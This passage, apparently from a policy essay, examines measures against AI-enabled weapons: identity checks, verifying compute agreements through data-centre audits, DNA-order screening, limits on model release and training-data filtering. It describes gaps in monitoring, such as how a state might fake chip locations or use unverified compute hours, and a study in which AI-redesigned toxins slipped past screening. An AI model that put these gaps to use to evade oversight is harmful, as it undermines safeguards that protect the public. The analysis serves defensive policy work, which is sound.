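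Collecting identity documents also creates a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users from one of its contractors. Some people, such as dissidents and victims of violent partners, also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A company could avoid much of this harm by asking for documents only when someone wants advanced help with biology or hacking.

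### Auditing data centres

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. Harack and colleagues attribute this to chips being physical objects, which outsiders can control more easily than data or algorithms. Under their plan, data centres would install special hardware that monitors what the chips do. The states would also build a data centre that all of them had checked, where software could examine sensitive records and report only whether someone had broken the rules.

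*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check that the other was not training a very large model. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since replies take longer from farther away. A state could fake the result if it extracted the chip's secret key.

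The operators would then account for their chips' time by declaring each job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The unverified time must be too short for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors verify 95% of them. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for a modern chip, the other 360,000 hours allow about 5 × 10²³ operations. The American government's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. If a ban used the same threshold, the site would pass, because the unverified hours would provide only about half a per cent of that amount.

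The same hours would be more than enough to misuse a model that already exists. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10¹⁵ operations to write an answer of 10,000 tokens. The unverified time at this one site would be enough for about 500 million such answers. Even if the chips were much less efficient at answering than at training, the inspectors could not expect to notice one forbidden conversation. The drug company that found 40,000 toxic molecules used one of its own servers for a few hours.

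One method that Scher and Thiergart find especially promising would sharply limit the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could no longer take part efficiently in a large training run, but it could still produce text. This is a sensible way to let ordinary business continue under a limit on training, but it does not prevent forbidden uses. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring inference, the running of finished models, requires inspectors to know about all the inference taking place. They suggest guarding a model so closely that its parameters never leave the data centre, which is impossible once a developer has published them.

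Both groups of researchers are fairly optimistic about what states could verify if they wanted to. Harack and colleagues reach this view on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites. But their conclusion depends on years of preparation, and even then they expect detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain very hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods also need years of development. They note that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together support a secret training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

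*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, examines how states could verify limits on research into better algorithms during a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such research is even harder to check than training. The paper lists 28 possible methods, including reviews of training code, search warrants and protection for whistleblowers, and describes some as not ready and others as possibly undesirable. Whistleblowers and warrants would be more useful against misuse than counting chips, because a colleague can report a plan that needs only one computer, though a person working alone has no colleague to report them.

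The greatest drawback of these audits is that they could expose secrets. The same data centre may hold companies' trade secrets and serve an intelligence agency. A government will not let a rival's inspectors in unless it trusts the equipment to reveal nothing beyond what the audit is meant to check, and few governments would trust equipment that the rival had built.

### Screening orders for DNA

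Someone who has designed a virus on a computer must still turn the design into physical genetic material. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, and many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and ask questions about the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, agree to do both and say they supply about 80% of the world market. Screening works equally well whether the design came from a commercial model, an open-weight model run at home or a textbook.

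But buyers can look for a company that screens badly or not at all. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the orders. American law did not require the companies to screen, and the buyers worked for a real research organisation, so the test is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of careless staff. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they can avoid outside screening unless the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

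AI may also make comparison with known sequences less reliable. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to change the sequences of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, while keeping their predicted structures. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After the suppliers improved their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The study suggests that screening can keep up with design tools if someone tests and updates it regularly.

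Screening DNA orders exposes less of people's private lives than reading their conversations with a chatbot, though an order can reveal a company's unpublished research. Some systems encrypt the sequences so that the screening service never sees them. Cost is a greater difficulty, because careful companies pay for checks that their competitors can skip. In 2024 the US government tried to correct this by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise those rules. A law requiring every company and machine to screen orders would remove the advantage of skipping the checks, at least within one country.

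### Investigating, guarding bottlenecks or restricting models

Some governments may prefer to keep a ban on use and improve investigations. This costs the least, does not intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and can work quickly. The OPCW can send a team within 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), and a similar standing team is clearly needed for outbreaks. States could promise access in advance, as the League's committee wanted, and AI companies could have a duty to preserve records after an attack. These measures suit attacks on power grids, where the victims recover and the culprit may attack again. They are also necessary under any stricter system, since every check sometimes fails. They come too late to be the main defence against a pandemic.

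The case for adding checks at physical bottlenecks is that an attacker cannot download DNA. Suppose that usage monitoring, customer identification and DNA screening would each stop half of all attackers. If the checks worked independently, only one attacker in eight would get past all three. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the first two, so he has an even chance of getting through. Screening that stopped 90% of attackers would cut his chance to one in ten, while improving the other two checks would not affect it. This is a strong argument for spending on DNA screening first. The argument does not apply to hacking, because a hacker doesn't need to order anything except perhaps a rented server.

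The remaining option is to restrict the release or development of some models. A developer could test each model before publishing it, and keep it on company servers if it gave substantial help with weapons. This would keep the number of people with access small enough for monitoring and identification to work. Training a large model also takes far more computing than misusing one, so a limit on training is easier to verify than a ban on use. But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit.

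Restrictions on release also take useful tools away from defenders, such as the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its servers. And they achieve little if a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model a few months later. The argument over whether to regulate uses or models is therefore partly about how much a delay is worth. One country's restriction alone may only gain time for vaccines and better screening, but that could still justify restricting a model that makes a pandemic much easier to start.

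A narrower option is to remove the dangerous knowledge before release. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data of small open-weight models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted relearning the removed material even when trained on 300 million tokens of it. But they could use such information when a user included it in the prompt, so the method would hinder beginners more than specialists. Nobody has shown that it works as well for the largest models.

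These positions are compatible, and the case for each depends on the harm. Mandatory DNA screening imposes a fairly small burden and does not require anyone to predict what AI will be able to do. A ban on releasing a model imposes a much larger burden, so a government should have test results showing that the model adds a serious danger.

### Defence and aid to victims

The League's committee had more confidence in protection than in controlling factories. It thought a good public health service in peacetime was the best defence against germs, although no service was certain to stop every epidemic. Such a service is useful even if nobody attacks, because hospitals need the same tests, masks and vaccines in a natural epidemic.

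Speed is the main limit. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine against it less than 11 months later. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast, but well over a million people had already died. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. Protecting electricity and water supplies means having spare transformers, fuel for generators and staff who can still operate the equipment by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.

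A promise of help can also make an agreement easier to accept, because a state that gives up a weapon wants to know who will protect it. The Trench's *Contributions from the 1925 Geneva Protocol to the BTWC* (2025) attributes the League's failure to reach any other agreement on weapons partly to its failure to settle this question. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses it better by requiring the OPCW to assist members who ask for protection against a chemical attack. The Biological Weapons Convention also promises victims assistance but has no organisation to deliver it.

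Someone also has to pay for this help. In 1932 the committee was asked whether a country under attack should receive it free of charge, but did not discuss the question because it considered it outside its task. In August 2026 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention were still arguing over who may contribute to a fund for cooperation and assistance.
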